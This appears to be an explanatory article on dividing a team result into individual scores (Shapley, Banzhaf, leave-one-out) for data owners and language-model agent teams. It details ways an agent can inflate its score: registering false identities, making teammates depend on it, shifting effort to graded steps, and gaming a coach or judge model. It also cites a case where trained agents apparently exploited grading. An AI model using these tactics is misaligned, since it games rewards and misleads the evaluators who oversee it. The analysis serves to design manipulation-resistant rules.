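# How agents can inflate their measured contribution to a team result, and which scoring rules resist it

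## How a team result is divided into individual scores

Credit assignment is the problem of working out how much each member of a team contributed to the team's result. It comes up when several hospitals pool medical images to train one diagnostic model, and when several AI agents split a programming task between them. The evaluator can usually observe the joint result, such as the model's accuracy or the number of tests the code passes, but can't directly observe what each member added. So the evaluator uses a rule to turn the joint result into individual scores, and uses those scores to pay people, drop agents from the team, or decide which behaviour to reinforce when training an AI system.

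An agent that knows the scoring rule can sometimes raise its own score without changing the team's result. The crudest way is to join under two names and collect two shares. Whether such a trick works depends on how the rule defines a score.

### The scoring rules

Most of the rules come from cooperative game theory, the branch of mathematics that studies what groups of players can achieve together. Write N for the whole team and n for the number of agents in it. A *coalition* is any subset S of the team, including the whole team. The *value function* v(S) is the result that coalition S would achieve by itself, and v(∅) = 0 for the empty coalition. The *marginal contribution* of agent i to a coalition that lacks it is the change in the coalition's result when i joins:

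v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)

The *leave-one-out score* uses only one of these differences, the full team's result minus the result of the team without the agent:

LOOᵢ = v(N) − v(N∖{i})

The *counterfactual team* is the team without the agent. It does not normally exist, so the evaluator has to run it separately or estimate its result.

The *Shapley value*, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in the early 1950s, averages over many comparisons. Imagine the agents arriving one at a time, and give each agent the change in the result at the moment it arrives. An agent's Shapley value is its average over all n! possible orders of arrival:

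Shapleyᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over all coalitions S that do not contain i, and the first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the members of S arrive before i. *Replication Robust Payoff Allocation in Submodular Cooperative Games* (Han, Wooldridge and colleagues, 2020) lists four properties that only this rule satisfies together. The scores add up to the team result (*efficiency*). Two agents with the same marginal contribution to every coalition get the same score. An agent that never changes any coalition's result gets zero. If the evaluator adds two games together, each agent's score in the combined game is the sum of its scores in the two.

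The *raw Banzhaf value*, a common measure of voting power, gives every coalition of the other agents the same weight:

Banzhafᵢ = (1 / 2ⁿ⁻¹) × Σ [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Raw Banzhaf scores may not add up to the team result, v(N). The *normalized Banzhaf value* makes them do so by multiplying each score by v(N) and dividing by the sum of all the raw scores.

Leave-one-out, Shapley and raw Banzhaf are all *semivalues*, which are weighted averages of an agent's marginal contributions, with weights that depend only on coalition size. *Rethinking Data Shapley for Data Selection Tasks* (2024) states that the weights must sum to 1 over all coalitions of the other agents. *Is Data Shapley Not Better than Random in Data Selection?* (2026) gives an equivalent description, in which a semivalue is the agent's average marginal contribution to a coalition drawn by first choosing a size between 0 and n −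 1 and then choosing a random coalition of that size. Shapley makes every size equally likely, Banzhaf draws the size from a binomial distribution, which favours middling sizes, and leave-one-out always uses size n − 1.

*Equal division* gives each listed identity v(N)/n, regardless of its marginal contributions. The evaluator needs only the result and the list of members. Equal division is not a semivalue, because an agent that contributes nothing still gets a share.

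### Two small teams

Two examples, each with a team of two agents, A and B, show how far the rules can disagree. In the complements team, the agents can only succeed together, so v(A) = v(B) = 0 and v(AB) = 1. For example, one agent might hold an encrypted file and the other the key. In the substitutes team, either agent can do the whole job alone, so v(A) = v(B) = v(AB) = 1. For example, both might already know the answer to the question.

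In the complements team, A adds 0 if it arrives first and 1 if it arrives second, so its Shapley value, the average of the two, is 1/2. In the substitutes team, A adds 1 if it arrives first and 0 if it arrives second, which also averages to 1/2. The leave-one-out score counts only the case in which A arrives second, so it is 1 in the complements team and 0 in the substitutes team.

With two agents, the Shapley and raw Banzhaf values are always equal, because both rules average over the same two coalitions and give each half the weight. The values differ for a third team, in which A is indispensable and needs one helper, either B or C, to produce a result of 1.

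| Rule | Complements (A, B) | Substitutes (A, B) | A plus either B or C (A, B, C) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leave-one-out | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Shapley | 1/2, 1/2 | 1/2, 1/2 | 2/3, 1/6, 1/6 |
| Raw Banzhaf | 1/2, 1/2 | 1/2, 1/2 | 3/4, 1/4, 1/4 |
| Normalized Banzhaf | 1/2, 1/2 | 1/2, 1/2 | 3/5, 1/5, 1/5 |
| Equal division | 1/2, 1/2 | 1/2, 1/2 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |

An evaluator who paid agents their leave-one-out scores as money would pay a total of 2 for a result worth 1 in the complements team, and 0 for the same result in the substitutes team.

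No choice of rule removes the disagreement. *Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs* (Ben-Gal and Tong, 2026) proved that one fixed number per agent can account for the value of every coalition only if the agents never interact, meaning that each agent adds the same amount whoever else is present. In the substitutes team, each agent's number would have to be 1 to match v(A) and v(B), but the two numbers would then add up to 2, while the pair produces 1. The Shapley and Banzhaf values average an agent's different marginal contributions into one score, and leave-one-out uses only one of them. Under any of these rules, an agent can try to raise its score by looking for the marginal contributions that the rule weights most.

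### Scoring teams of language-model agents

In a textbook game v is given, but for a team of language-model agents evaluators have to obtain it. Each agent in such a team is a large language model with a role, instructions and often tools, such as a search engine or a code interpreter. Many teams also have an orchestrator, an agent that hands out subtasks and assembles the final answer.

The most direct method, leave-one-out, is to remove an agent and run the team again. *Agents that Matter* (Lu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested it on four benchmarks. The teams had four to six agents, few enough to run every coalition and compute exact Shapley values for comparison. Six agents form 63 non-empty coalitions, whereas leave-one-out needs only the full team and six reduced ones. The two rules mostly ranked agents alike, with average rank correlations between 0.66 and 0.82 depending on the kind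 of intervention. Methods that run many coalitions used 2.2 to 11.9 times as many tokens (the word fragments used to measure model usage) as leave-one-out. When the intervention was removal, the rankings were more stable if the team had one essential agent, such as the orchestrator. *Agent That Matters*, a workshop version of the work, reports a similar pattern in MetaGPT, a simulated software company staffed by language models. Removing the Product Manager could make the whole project fail, while the QA Engineer added little or did harm.

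On WorkBench, a benchmark of office tasks, the correlation fell to between 0.10 and 0.50. As in the substitutes team, two agents had the same generalist role, and the second added nothing once the first was present. Leave-one-out gave most of the team a score near zero, while the Shapley value still credited those agents for what they added in smaller coalitions.

Deleting an orchestrator usually stops the system from running. A common workaround is to assign a value of zero to any team that cannot run, but this credits the orchestrator with the entire result, because no other agent can take over its job. Lu and colleagues also tried replacing an agent's underlying model while keeping its role. On one benchmark, in teams with an orchestrator, this spread credit much more evenly than removing agents did, so the score depends on what the evaluator puts in the agent's place.

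Leave-one-out scores also serve as training rewards. Li, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-agent Collaboration*, trained pairs in which a Thinker writes out reasoning and a Solver gives the final answer. The Thinker's credit is the pair's result minus the result of the Solver working alone. The Solver has no leave-one-out score, because a team without it gives no answer. In their main comparison, this reward beat a shared one by 1.0 to 2.2 percentage points on MATH500, a set of math problems, for all four models they trained, with mixed results on other tests. *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) also uses a leave-one-out reward, although it presents the reward as an approximation of the Shapley value. Each worker agent's score is the result of the run minus the result with only that agent masked out. Manipulation affects leave-one-out scores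 and Shapley values differently.

A method called C3 needs less computation and gives finer-grained scores. It starts from the trace, the record of every message and tool call in a run. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Trace Is the State*, go back to a point where an agent wrote a message, draw several alternative messages from the same agent, and let the rest of the team finish the task from each one. A message's score is its average final reward minus the average reward of the alternatives. With four continuations per alternative, C3's ranking of messages correlated at 0.69 with a reference built from sixteen continuations, while two such references correlated with each other at only 0.73. The correlation was 0.29 for a learned critic, a model trained to predict the reward from the same runs.

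Unlike removal, C3 measures whether a message was better than what the same agent would otherwise have written, so an agent whose messages are all equally good scores near zero however badly the team needs it. The replay is exact only if the trace contains everything that affects what happens next. Random components are harmless if the replay draws them afresh, but unrecorded state, such as a website that has changed since the original run, removes the guarantee. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit assignment for language models, adds that feeding old text back into a model does not restore the model's exact internal state, and that hidden state can make even the sign of an agent's credit impossible to determine from text alone. Zhang counted 56 core methods up to July 2026, only four of them for teams.

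Replay can also simulate whole coalitions of agents. *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (Yang, Mallick and colleagues, 2025) proposes keeping the trace until an absent agent's first turn. After that, the remaining agents write new messages, while absent agents output nothing or follow a fixed baseline. This gives a value v(S) for every coalition S, from which each agent's Shapley value can be calculated. The paper is theoretical and reports no experiments.

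The third method is to have another model grade the agents' actions. In *Scaling Multiagent Systems with Process Rewards* (Li, Ren and Yan, 2026), a "coach" model graded every action from 0 to 10, given the agent's role, what the agent had seen, and what its tools returned. If an agent fails because an earlier agent never saved a file, the coach is supposed to mark down the earlier agent. This method gives plenty of feedback per run and needs no reruns, but the grade only estimates quality and doesn't measure a difference between two results.

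A judge model can instead estimate how the team would have done without an agent. Lu and colleagues checked such estimates against real removals on PlanCraft, a planning benchmark set in Minecraft, and the two disagreed in 30 to 52 percent of cases. Most errors were predictions that the team would succeed without the agent when it actually failed. GPT-5.4 was no better at this than the smaller GPT-5-mini. Overestimating how well the team would do without an agent lowers that agent's leave-one-out score, so a judge with this bias undervalues agents the team needed.

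Jiang, Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, use the model for a narrower task. It traces each part of the output that earns points back through the messages that supported it, to the smallest sets of agents whose work suffices. The scores are then calculated from those sets using Shapley values. In a three-agent medical question-answering team, this took 85.7 percent fewer model calls than running every coalition, and its ranking agreed well with the exhaustive one (a Kendall correlation of 0.814). The support links depend on the model's reading of the trace, and Jiang and colleagues do not claim that they are the only possible set.

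### What the scores are for

What counts as a successful manipulation depends on how the score is used. When scores are rewards in reinforcement learning, training makes high-scoring behaviour more frequent, whether or not the agent internally represents the scoring rule. When the evaluator uses scores to select agents, an agent needs a score on the right side of the cutoff. Lu and colleagues, for example, used scores to choose which agents' instructions to rewrite. On a coding benchmark, rewriting two agents' instructions worked about as well as rewriting all four (69.8 versus 69.3 percent success).

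Agents have the most direct incentive to inflate their scores when the scores determine payment. In *Shapley-Coop*, self-interested language-model agents negotiate and then redistribute the proceeds of a joint task according to estimates of their marginal contributions. When scores determine payment, an agent cares about the total it collects across all its identities. For ranking, only the order matters, and multiplying every score by a positive constant leaves the order unchanged (*Data Banzhaf*, 2022). A ranking therefore doesn't need efficiency, but a payment scheme with a fixed budget does.

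### Three ways to raise a score

In *false-name manipulation*, one agent takes part under several identities. Suppose A, in the substitutes team, submits its answer again under the name A′. The team now has three interchangeable members, and the Shapley value gives each identity 1/3. A's total score rises from 1/2 to 2/3, and B's falls to 1/3. The *manipulation gain*, A's total score after the manipulation divided by its honest score, is 4/3; a gain of 1 would mean that A's score hadn't changed. This is *replication*, because A′ submits a copy. Han and colleagues prove that the Shapley value is vulnerable to replication in a broad class of games. In a *pure split*, the agent divides one contribution among its identities without copying anything, as when an author submits two halves of a chapter under two names.

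To do this, A needs to know only that the evaluator scores identities separately, and it needs a way to register another one. Some language-model teams provide that by design, since an orchestrator that can spawn sub-agents decides how many identities the team contains. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) includes the decision to spawn among the things that credit has to cover. This vulnerability matters most when the sub-agents' scores are credited to the orchestrator.

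An agent can also leave the team result alone and make the counterfactual team worse. In the substitutes team A's honest leave-one-out score is v(AB) − v(B) = 0, because B manages perfectly well without A. Now let A store the data that both of them use in a format only A can open, and read it out to B on request. Together they still produce 1. B alone produces 0, and A's score rises from 0 to 1. (The manipulation gain is undefined here, because the honest score is 0.)

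This works only if A knows what B depends on and the damage persists when the evaluator removes A. Whether it persists depends on how the evaluator builds the counterfactual team. The replay scheme of Yang and colleagues rewinds to a point before the absent agent acted, which removes anything A did during the run from the comparison. The Thinker–Solver method of Li and colleagues similarly requires that the counterfactual not depend on what the absent agent did in the run under evaluation. *Who Deserves the Reward?* instead masks one worker in a finished run and preserves the other agents and their interactions, so harm that the worker did to another agent's work could remain. Yang and colleagues also argue that sabotage cannot raise an agent's own share under the Shapley value, a claim that needs separate examination.

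Finally, an agent can inflate its score by moving its effort to the steps that the evaluator scores, which requires neither a second identity nor a vulnerable teammate. The training reward in *Who Deserves the Reward?* includes a term for tool use, which is the average validity of an agent's tool calls, or zero if it makes none. An agent whose subtask needs no tool could therefore earn the full term with one trivial, valid call.

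Something like this may have happened in the coach experiment of Li and colleagues, where a team of three agents built data-analysis pipelines. The coach graded number-prediction tasks 0.51 to 1.80 points higher than classification tasks on its ten-point scale. Over the second half of training, success on the classification tasks fell from 56.2 percent back to its starting level of 43.8, while success on the number-prediction tasks held at 87.5. Li and colleagues suspect that the agents learned to exploit this difference in grading, but six held-out tasks are too few to confirm it. An agent that does this deliberately has to know which steps earn points, though it already controls its own effort. A trained agent doesn't need that knowledge, because training can find the steps that earn points by trial and error.

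### Gaming the division and gaming the measurement

An agent can inflate its score by gaming either the division of the team result or its measurement. Gaming the division shifts the shares but leaves the measured result accurate. When A enters the substitutes team twice, the result is still 1, but A takes some of B's credit. Under an efficient rule, any credit an agent gains this way is lost by other agents. Under leave-one-out, the others need not lose any, and the evaluator may instead give out too much credit in total. Gaming the measurement makes the team result look better than it is, for example with code that a judge model rates highly but that fails its tests. All the agents can gain from this at once, and even a perfectly fair rule would be dividing a false total.

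A second training reward from Li and colleagues, called SEPO, keeps the two problems separate. An external checker first marks the final answer right (+1) or wrong (−1). The Thinker and the Solver then grade themselves and each other, and by default those grades move an agent's reward by at most 0.2. Inflated grades can't change the checker's mark, but they can give an agent more of the credit for a right answer or more of the blame for a wrong one. The coach in the data-analysis experiment saw the true answers only when grading the last agent's final action. For all other actions, its grade was the only measurement. The two problems can still affect each other. An experiment in Park's *Strong Sub-Agents in a Monitored “Private” Channel Under a Weak RL Supervisor* suggests that the rule for dividing a judge's reward influences how hard a team games the judge.

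An agent that uses false names, or weakens the counterfactual team that would remain without it, changes how the result is divided but not the total, since v(N), the full team's value, is still measured correctly. An agent that moves effort to scored steps takes credit from its teammates if the step grades only divide a result that somebody has checked independently, but inflates the total if the grades are used in place of the result.

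Evaluators can also bias the division. Diehl and Wilson (2025), in *Semivalue-based data valuation is arbitrary and gameable*, studied scores for the individual records in a training set. A standard regression with 100 variables has no unique solution on fewer than 100 records, so the evaluator has to decide what such a small coalition is worth, much as they would for an agent team without its orchestrator. Several answers are defensible, and choosing a different one can move large amounts of credit between records without changing the model trained on all the data. Diehl and Wilson give algorithms that need little computation to search for the defensible answer that most favours a chosen group.

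## When splitting or merging identities raises a score

When A joins a team under two names, the scoring rule treats the names as two agents. In the complements team, where A and B can only succeed together, each has a Shapley value of 1/2 if A uses one name. Suppose A holds the key to B's encrypted file and gives half of the key to each of two identities, A₁ and A₂. The team now needs A₁, A₂ and B to succeed. Whoever arrives last completes the result and gets the credit, and each of the three is equally likely to arrive last, so each has a Shapley value of 1/3. This raises A's total to 2/3 and lowers B's score to 1/3.

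The same reasoning covers larger teams. If n agents are all indispensable and one of them splits into k indispensable parts, the team has n + k − 1 identities with equal scores. The splitter's total rises from 1/n to k/(n + k − 1), so:

manipulation gain = nk / (n + k − 1)

*Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) derives this formula and works out when the agent should stop adding identities. Going from k to k + 1 identities raises its share by (n − 1) / [(n + k − 1)(n + k)], a gain that shrinks quickly as k grows. In a team of two, the second identity adds 1/6 of the result, the third 1/12, the fourth 1/20 and the fifth 1/30. If each extra identity costs 0.04 to register and run, A does best with four in total. If identities are free, A always gains from adding one more, and its share approaches the whole result.

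B can split too, though. Aziz and Paterson (2009) point out in *False name manipulations in weighted voting games* that every agent in such a team has the same motive to split, and if they all do, they are equal again. If registering identities costs anything, they all end up worse off than if nobody had split.

In the substitutes team, one copy raises A's Shapley total from 1/2 to 2/3, and further copies raise it more. The first identity to arrive gets the credit, so with k identities A's total is k/(k + 1). *Replication-Robust Payoff-Allocation for Machine Learning Data Markets* (2020) proves more generally that a single copy never lowers an agent's Shapley total in a submodular game, provided that the copy adds nothing to a coalition that already contains the original. A game is submodular if an agent never adds more to a larger coalition than to a smaller one inside it.

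Copying lowers A's score in the complements team. If A₁ and A₂ each hold the whole key, B needs only one of them. This is the same as the earlier team of three, in which one indispensable agent needs either of two helpers and each helper's Shapley value is 1/6. A's total falls from 1/2 to 1/3 because either of its identities can now replace the other.

### The same manipulations under other rules

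The table gives A's total score across all its identities.

| Rule | Complements, honest | Split in two | Split in three | One copy | Substitutes, honest | One copy | Two copies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equal division | 1/2 | 2/3 | 3/4 | 2/3 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 3/4 |
| Leave-one-out | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Shapley | 1/2 | 2/3 | 3/4 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 3/4 |
| Raw Banzhaf | 1/2 | 1/2 | 3/8 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 3/8 |
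| Normalized Banzhaf | 1/2 | 2/3 | 3/4 | 2/5 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 3/4 |

Equal division gives every identity the same share, so in any team of n, A can multiply its share by nk/(n + k − 1) by splitting into k identities, even if the extra identities do nothing. Under leave-one-out, if A splits into k indispensable parts, each part scores 1, for a total of k. But if A adds a single copy of itself, the team no longer needs the original, and A's score falls to zero.

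Burnat and Davidson give one formula that covers every semivalue in the complements team. Write ω(m, s) for the weight that the semivalue puts on each coalition of size s in a team of m. An indispensable part adds something only when everyone else is already present, so the change in A's total when it splits into k parts is:

k × ω(k + 1, k) − ω(2, 1)

For Shapley, the two weights are 1/(k + 1) and 1/2, so the change is always positive and approaches 1/2 as k grows. For leave-one-out, both weights are 1 and the change is k − 1. For raw Banzhaf, the change is k/2ᵏ − 1/2, which is zero for two parts and negative for more. Normalizing the Banzhaf scores restores the gain, because B's raw score also falls, from 1/2 to 1/2ᵏ. All k + 1 identities then have the same raw score, so after rescaling A's identities together receive k/(k + 1) of the total.

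The raw Banzhaf value's indifference to a two-way split isn't special to these teams. Let an agent become identities i and j, and let S be any coalition of the others. Each identity can join S with or without the other one present, which gives four marginal contributions:

[v(S∪{i}) − v(S)] + [v(S∪{i,j}) − v(S∪{j})] + [v(S∪{j}) − v(S)] + [v(S∪{i,j}) − v(S∪{i})] = 2 × [v(S∪{i,j}) − v(S)]

The middle terms cancel, leaving twice the honest agent's marginal contribution to S. The extra identity also doubles the number of coalitions in the average, so the agent's total score stays the same. Lehrer (1988), in *An axiomatization of the Banzhaf value*, used a condition on merging two players to distinguish the Banzhaf value from all other semivalues.

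This protection doesn't extend to three identities. Suppose A's key is split into three parts, any two of which work as the whole key. A part is decisive when B and exactly one other part are present, which happens in two of the eight coalitions of the other identities. Each part therefore scores 1/4, and A's raw Banzhaf total rises from 1/2 to 3/4, a factor of 3/2. The same split leaves A's Shapley total at 1/2. Burnat and Davidson derive a loss for three or more parts, but that result holds when every part is indispensable, not in general.

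### What decides whether a split pays

For a team of A and one other agent B, some algebra with the Shapley formula gives an exact condition. When A becomes A₁ and A₂, its Shapley total changes by:

(1/6) × { [v(A₁A₂B) − v(A₁B) − v(A₂B) + v(B)] − [v(A₁A₂) − v(A₁) − v(A₂)] }

The first bracket is the complementarity of the two identities when B is present, meaning how much more they add together than separately. The second is their complementarity without B. So splitting raises A's score if B's presence makes the two identities more complementary. The brackets are 1 and 0 in the split complements team, and 0 and −1 in the substitutes team with a copy, so A gains 1/6 in both cases. With a copy in the complements team they are −1 and 0, and A loses 1/6.

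Segal (2003), in *Collusion, Exclusion, and Inclusion in Random-Order Bargaining*, proved the corresponding condition for larger games in which two players collude by putting their resources in one player's hands. Collusion benefits the pair when the other players reduce the pair's complementarity and harms the pair when they increase it. Splitting is the reverse operation, so it has the opposite effect in each case.

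In weighted voting games, splitting can raise or lower a player's share depending on the quota. Each player has a weight, and a coalition produces 1 if its combined weight reaches the quota and 0 otherwise. Suppose A and B each have weight 5, so that A's share without splitting is 1/2 whether the quota is 10 or 6. With a quota of 10, every identity is needed, so A's share rises to 2/3 if it splits in two and to 5/6 if it splits into five identities of weight 1. With a quota of 6, B needs only one of A's identities, so A gets credit only if B arrives before all of them. A's share then falls to 1/3 with two identities and to 1/6 with five.

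*False-Name Manipulations in Weighted Voting Games* (Aziz, Bachrach and colleagues, 2011) uses the quota-of-6 game as an example. It reports the five-way loss correctly but mistakenly gives the two-way split as a gain of 4/3. It counts whichever identity arrives second as decisive, but if both of A's identities arrive before B, their combined weight is only 5 and B is decisive.

Whether splitting raises or lowers an agent's score can also depend on the scoring rule. If A has weight 2, four others have weight 1 each and the quota is 5, splitting A into two identities of weight 1 lowers its combined Shapley share from 2/5 to 1/3. Under the normalized Banzhaf index, the same split raises its combined share from 5/17 to 1/3.

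### Splitting a data set

Lee, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Faithful Group Shapley Value*, study owners who contribute whole data sets to a training pool and receive a Shapley value for each set. An owner might register several companies and give each one part of the data, which they call a shell company attack. Let Ū(s) be the expected performance of a model trained on s records drawn at random from the same source. Their proposition says that dividing a data set in two raises its expected total if, for every s:

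Ū(s + 3) − 3Ū(s + 2) + 3Ū(s + 1) − Ū(s) > 0

Economists call a condition of this form prudence. With diminishing returns, each extra record adds less than the one before. Prudence is the further condition that the drop from one record's contribution to the next gets smaller as the data set grows.

Diminishing returns alone don't guarantee that splitting an identity raises its owner's total score. In a small example, A owns two records, B owns one, and the first, second and third records in a pool add g₁, g₂ and g₃ to performance. By the Shapley formula, splitting A's records between two identities changes A's total by (g₁ − 2g₂ + g₃)/6, which is one-sixth of Lee and colleagues' expression at s = 0. If g₁, g₂ and g₃ are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, A's total rises from 0.563 to 0.583, a factor of about 1.04. If they are 5, 4 and 0, returns still diminish, but A's total falls from 6.5 to 6.

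Learning curves that flatten out gradually satisfy the condition, so an owner of ordinary training data has reason to expect some gain, though it may be small. The proposition is about averages over random data, so an owner with unusual records could lose instead. Lee and colleagues propose scoring every record separately and adding up each owner's scores.

### Merging and collusion

If an agent would lower its total score by splitting into two identities, two separate agents in the same positions would raise theirs by registering as one. *Merging and splitting in cooperative games* (Knudsen and Østerdal, 2005) shows that the Shapley value can reward either merging or splitting, even in convex games, where an agent adds at least as much to a larger coalition as to a smaller one inside it. In a team of four where coalitions of one, two, three and four agents produce 1, 3, 6 and 9, each agent's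 Shapley value is 9/4. Two of them would get a total of 9/2 separately and 14/3 as one. In a team of three where coalitions of one, two and three agents produce 1, 2 and 6, two agents would get a total of 4 separately and only 3.5 as one.

Segal splits the profit from collusion into two parts. Suppose player i controls j's resource, so that it becomes available exactly when i arrives. In orders where j would have arrived before i, this delays the resource (exclusion), and in orders where j would have arrived after i, it brings the resource forward (inclusion). According to Segal's 2000 working paper, exclusion is profitable when j is complementary to the other players in i's absence, and inclusion is profitable when j is a substitute for other players in i's presence. A complementary resource adds more the later it arrives, and a substitute adds more the earlier it arrives.

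*Collusion Properties of Values* (Haller, 1994) compares two kinds of agreement between a pair of players. Under a proxy agreement, one player acts for both. This lowers the pair's combined Shapley value in some weighted majority games, but never in a non-trivial majority game where everyone has one vote. Under an association agreement, whichever player arrives first brings the resources of both. When everyone has one vote, this lowers the pair's combined Shapley value if the quota is high enough, for the same reason that copying backfires in the complements team. Neither agreement changes the pair's combined Banzhaf value.

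An agent might also take over another's resources and keep the whole score. This never lowers its score under the Shapley value, as the political scientists Felsenthal and Machover showed in 1998, but it can under normalized Banzhaf. Aziz and colleagues give an example with a quota of 11, one player of weight 6, one of weight 5 and five of weight 1. If the largest player absorbs a player of weight 1, its share drops from 0.478 to 0.472. Absorbing a larger player can also yield a lower score than absorbing a smaller one. With a quota of 9 and weights 3, 3, 2, 1, 1 and 1, a player of weight 3 gets 0.400 if it absorbs the other player of weight 3, and 0.412 if it absorbs the player of weight 2.

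### How much an agent can gain, and whether it can find the right split

Aziz and colleagues proved that when an agent in a weighted voting game with n players splits into two identities, their combined Shapley value is at least 2/(n + 1) and at most 2n/(n + 1) times the agent's honest value. The lower limit holds because each order of arrival in which the honest agent is decisive gives two new orders, with the two identities side by side in its place, either way round. One of the identities is decisive in each new order, so there are at least twice as many favourable orders as before, out of n + 1 times as many orders in total. The upper limit equals the gain formula for indispensable agents with k = 2, so no two-way split gains more than one in a team of n that needs everyone.

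The proofs require only that the two identities together can do exactly what the honest agent could, and that adding a member never turns success into failure. They also cover graded results, such as the share of tests passed, because a graded result can be written as a sum of pass-or-fail results, one for each threshold, and an agent's Shapley value for the whole is the sum of its Shapley values for the parts. In a team of four, if extra members never lower the result, adding one identity multiplies an agent's Shapley total by at least 2/5 and at most 8/5.

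Under the normalized Banzhaf index, when a player splits into two identities, their combined share is at most twice and at least 1/n of the player's original share. Aziz and colleagues don't know whether the share can fall all the way to that lower limit, but they found games in which it falls by a factor of nearly √(n/2π). In these games, a player who could win alone divides its weight equally between two identities, and neither can win without help.

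*Worst-case Bounds on Power vs. Proportion in Weighted Voting Games* (Gafni, Lavi and Tennenholtz, 2021) allows a player to split into any number of identities. If one big player faces opponents of weight 1, it can split entirely into identities of weight 1. All voters are then interchangeable, so the big player gets a share equal to its proportion of the total weight. Under the Shapley value, this is at least half of what the best possible split would give it, so the player can guarantee itself a decent result without working out anyone's power.

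Finding a split that raises an agent's score can be hard in principle. Aziz and colleagues proved that deciding whether one exists is NP-hard under both the Shapley and normalized Banzhaf rules, so no algorithm can do it in polynomial time for every game unless P = NP. In their construction for normalized Banzhaf, A has a tiny weight and the quota is just above half of the others' combined weight. A can be decisive only if some of the others have weights that add up to exactly half of that total. Splitting raises A's score if such a group exists, and otherwise A scores zero whether or not it splits. A method for deciding whether splitting helps would therefore also decide whether a list of numbers can be divided into two groups with equal sums, a standard NP-hard problem. Gafni and colleagues report that Rey and Rothe later proved the general problem is hard for PP, a class that includes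 all of NP.

This hardness gives little protection in practice, because it depends on very large weights. With ordinary weights, an agent can try every split. Aziz and colleagues did so in random games with 5 to 24 players and average weights of 200, checking every two-way split into whole numbers. In every setting, more than 95.5 percent of games had at least one profitable split under Shapley, and more than 92.5 percent did under normalized Banzhaf. But fewer than 40 percent of the splits they tried were profitable under Shapley, and fewer than 45 percent under normalized Banzhaf, so an agent that picks a split at random is more likely to lose than to gain.

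In the teams of four to six language-model agents that Lu and colleagues scored, the computation would be trivial, since adding one identity to a team of six raises the number of non-empty coalitions only from 63 to 127. The harder problem is that the agent may not know what those coalitions would produce without running them. An agent doesn't have to calculate anything if it knows that the team needs every member and it can make each of its own parts indispensable.

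### Why no rule resists everything

A scoring rule is false-name-proof if no agent can raise its total by entering under several names. Burnat and Davidson prove that no rule that gives every reported identity its exact Shapley value is false-name-proof. The split in the complements team proves this, because exact Shapley scoring must give A 1/2 before the split and a total of 2/3 after it. The theorem holds even if the team's result is always 0 or 1 and adding members never lowers it.

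The theorem as stated rules out only the Shapley value, but the example rules out every efficient rule that gives interchangeable agents equal scores. Any such rule must give 1/2 each in the honest team and 1/3 each after the split. Equal division and normalized Banzhaf both fail for this reason.

A scoring rule can stop agents from gaining by splitting if every agent can achieve something alone and agents produce at least as much together as they do separately. Knudsen and Østerdal mention one that gives the whole result to the agent with the best solo performance, or divides it equally among those tied for best. An agent never gains by splitting because each part performs worse alone than the whole did. But the rule ignores everyone else's contribution, and two weaker agents can receive the whole result by merging if together they outperform the best solo performer.

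Knudsen and Østerdal proved that under every efficient, anonymous rule, agents can sometimes raise their combined score by merging or splitting. A rule is anonymous if scores depend on what coalitions produce and not on agents' names. If neither merging nor splitting ever raised their combined score, a merged agent would always get exactly the sum of its members' separate scores. Knudsen and Østerdal found a team in which this is impossible.

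The team has three agents. A and B each produce 1 alone and C produces 2. A and B together produce 4, either of them with C produces 3, and all three produce 6. If A and B merge, they leave a team of two in which the merged agent produces 4 alone, C produces 2, and together they produce 6. In another team, three identical agents produce 2 each alone, 4 in pairs and 6 together, so each must get 2. If two of them merge, the result is the same team of two, so the merged agent must get 4 and the other 2. A and B must therefore get 4 between them in the original team. They are interchangeable, so each gets 2, which leaves 2 for C.

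Now suppose B and C merge instead. The merged agent would get 4, the sum of their separate scores. It produces 3 alone, A produces 1, and together they produce 6. Four identical agents who produce 1 each alone, 2 in pairs, 3 in threes and 6 all together must get 1.5 each. If three of them merge, they form this same team of two, and the merged agent must get 4.5. It can't get both 4 and 4.5, so no such rule exists. Every team in the proof is convex and every agent produces something alone, so this holds even for a rule that only covers such teams.

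Some evaluators also want scores in the core, which means that no coalition gets less than it could produce by itself. This requirement can conflict with preventing gains from merging. When one indispensable agent needs either of two helpers, the only scores in the core give that agent everything and the helpers nothing. If the helpers merge, the team becomes the complements team, and any anonymous, efficient rule must raise their combined score from 0 to 1/2. For convex teams, however, Knudsen and Østerdal show that merging never raises agents' combined score under the Dutta–Ray solution, which picks the most equal scores in the core.

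A rule that resists both splitting and merging therefore has to give up efficiency or anonymity. Giving up efficiency isn't enough, since leave-one-out and raw Banzhaf both do so and agents can still gain under them by splitting or merging. A rule that gives up anonymity has to use information from outside the value function, such as evidence that two accounts have the same owner.

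## Rules designed to ignore how many identities an agent uses

A rule can stop agents from gaining by splitting into several identities if it scores something that splitting doesn't change, such as the skills in the team or the records in a data set.

### Scoring skills instead of agents

*Coalitional Games in Open Anonymous Environments* (Yokoo, Conitzer and colleagues, 2005) defines the value function over skills, where a skill can be anything an agent brings to the team, including a resource. Each agent declares its skills. The evaluator scores each declared skill as if it were a separate agent, then gives each agent the sum of its skills' scores. A skill's score doesn't depend on who declared it, so splitting skills across several identities or merging them under one doesn't change their total score. This works with any underlying scoring rule, including the Shapley value.

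The method removes the incentive to split by giving an agent that uses one name the credit it could have gained by splitting. Suppose A's key in the complements team consists of two halves that count as separate skills. The two halves and B's file each have a Shapley value of 1/3, so A gets 2/3 whether it uses one name or two. B is just as indispensable but gets 1/3, because its file counts as one skill. Whoever defines the skills therefore decides much of how credit is divided.

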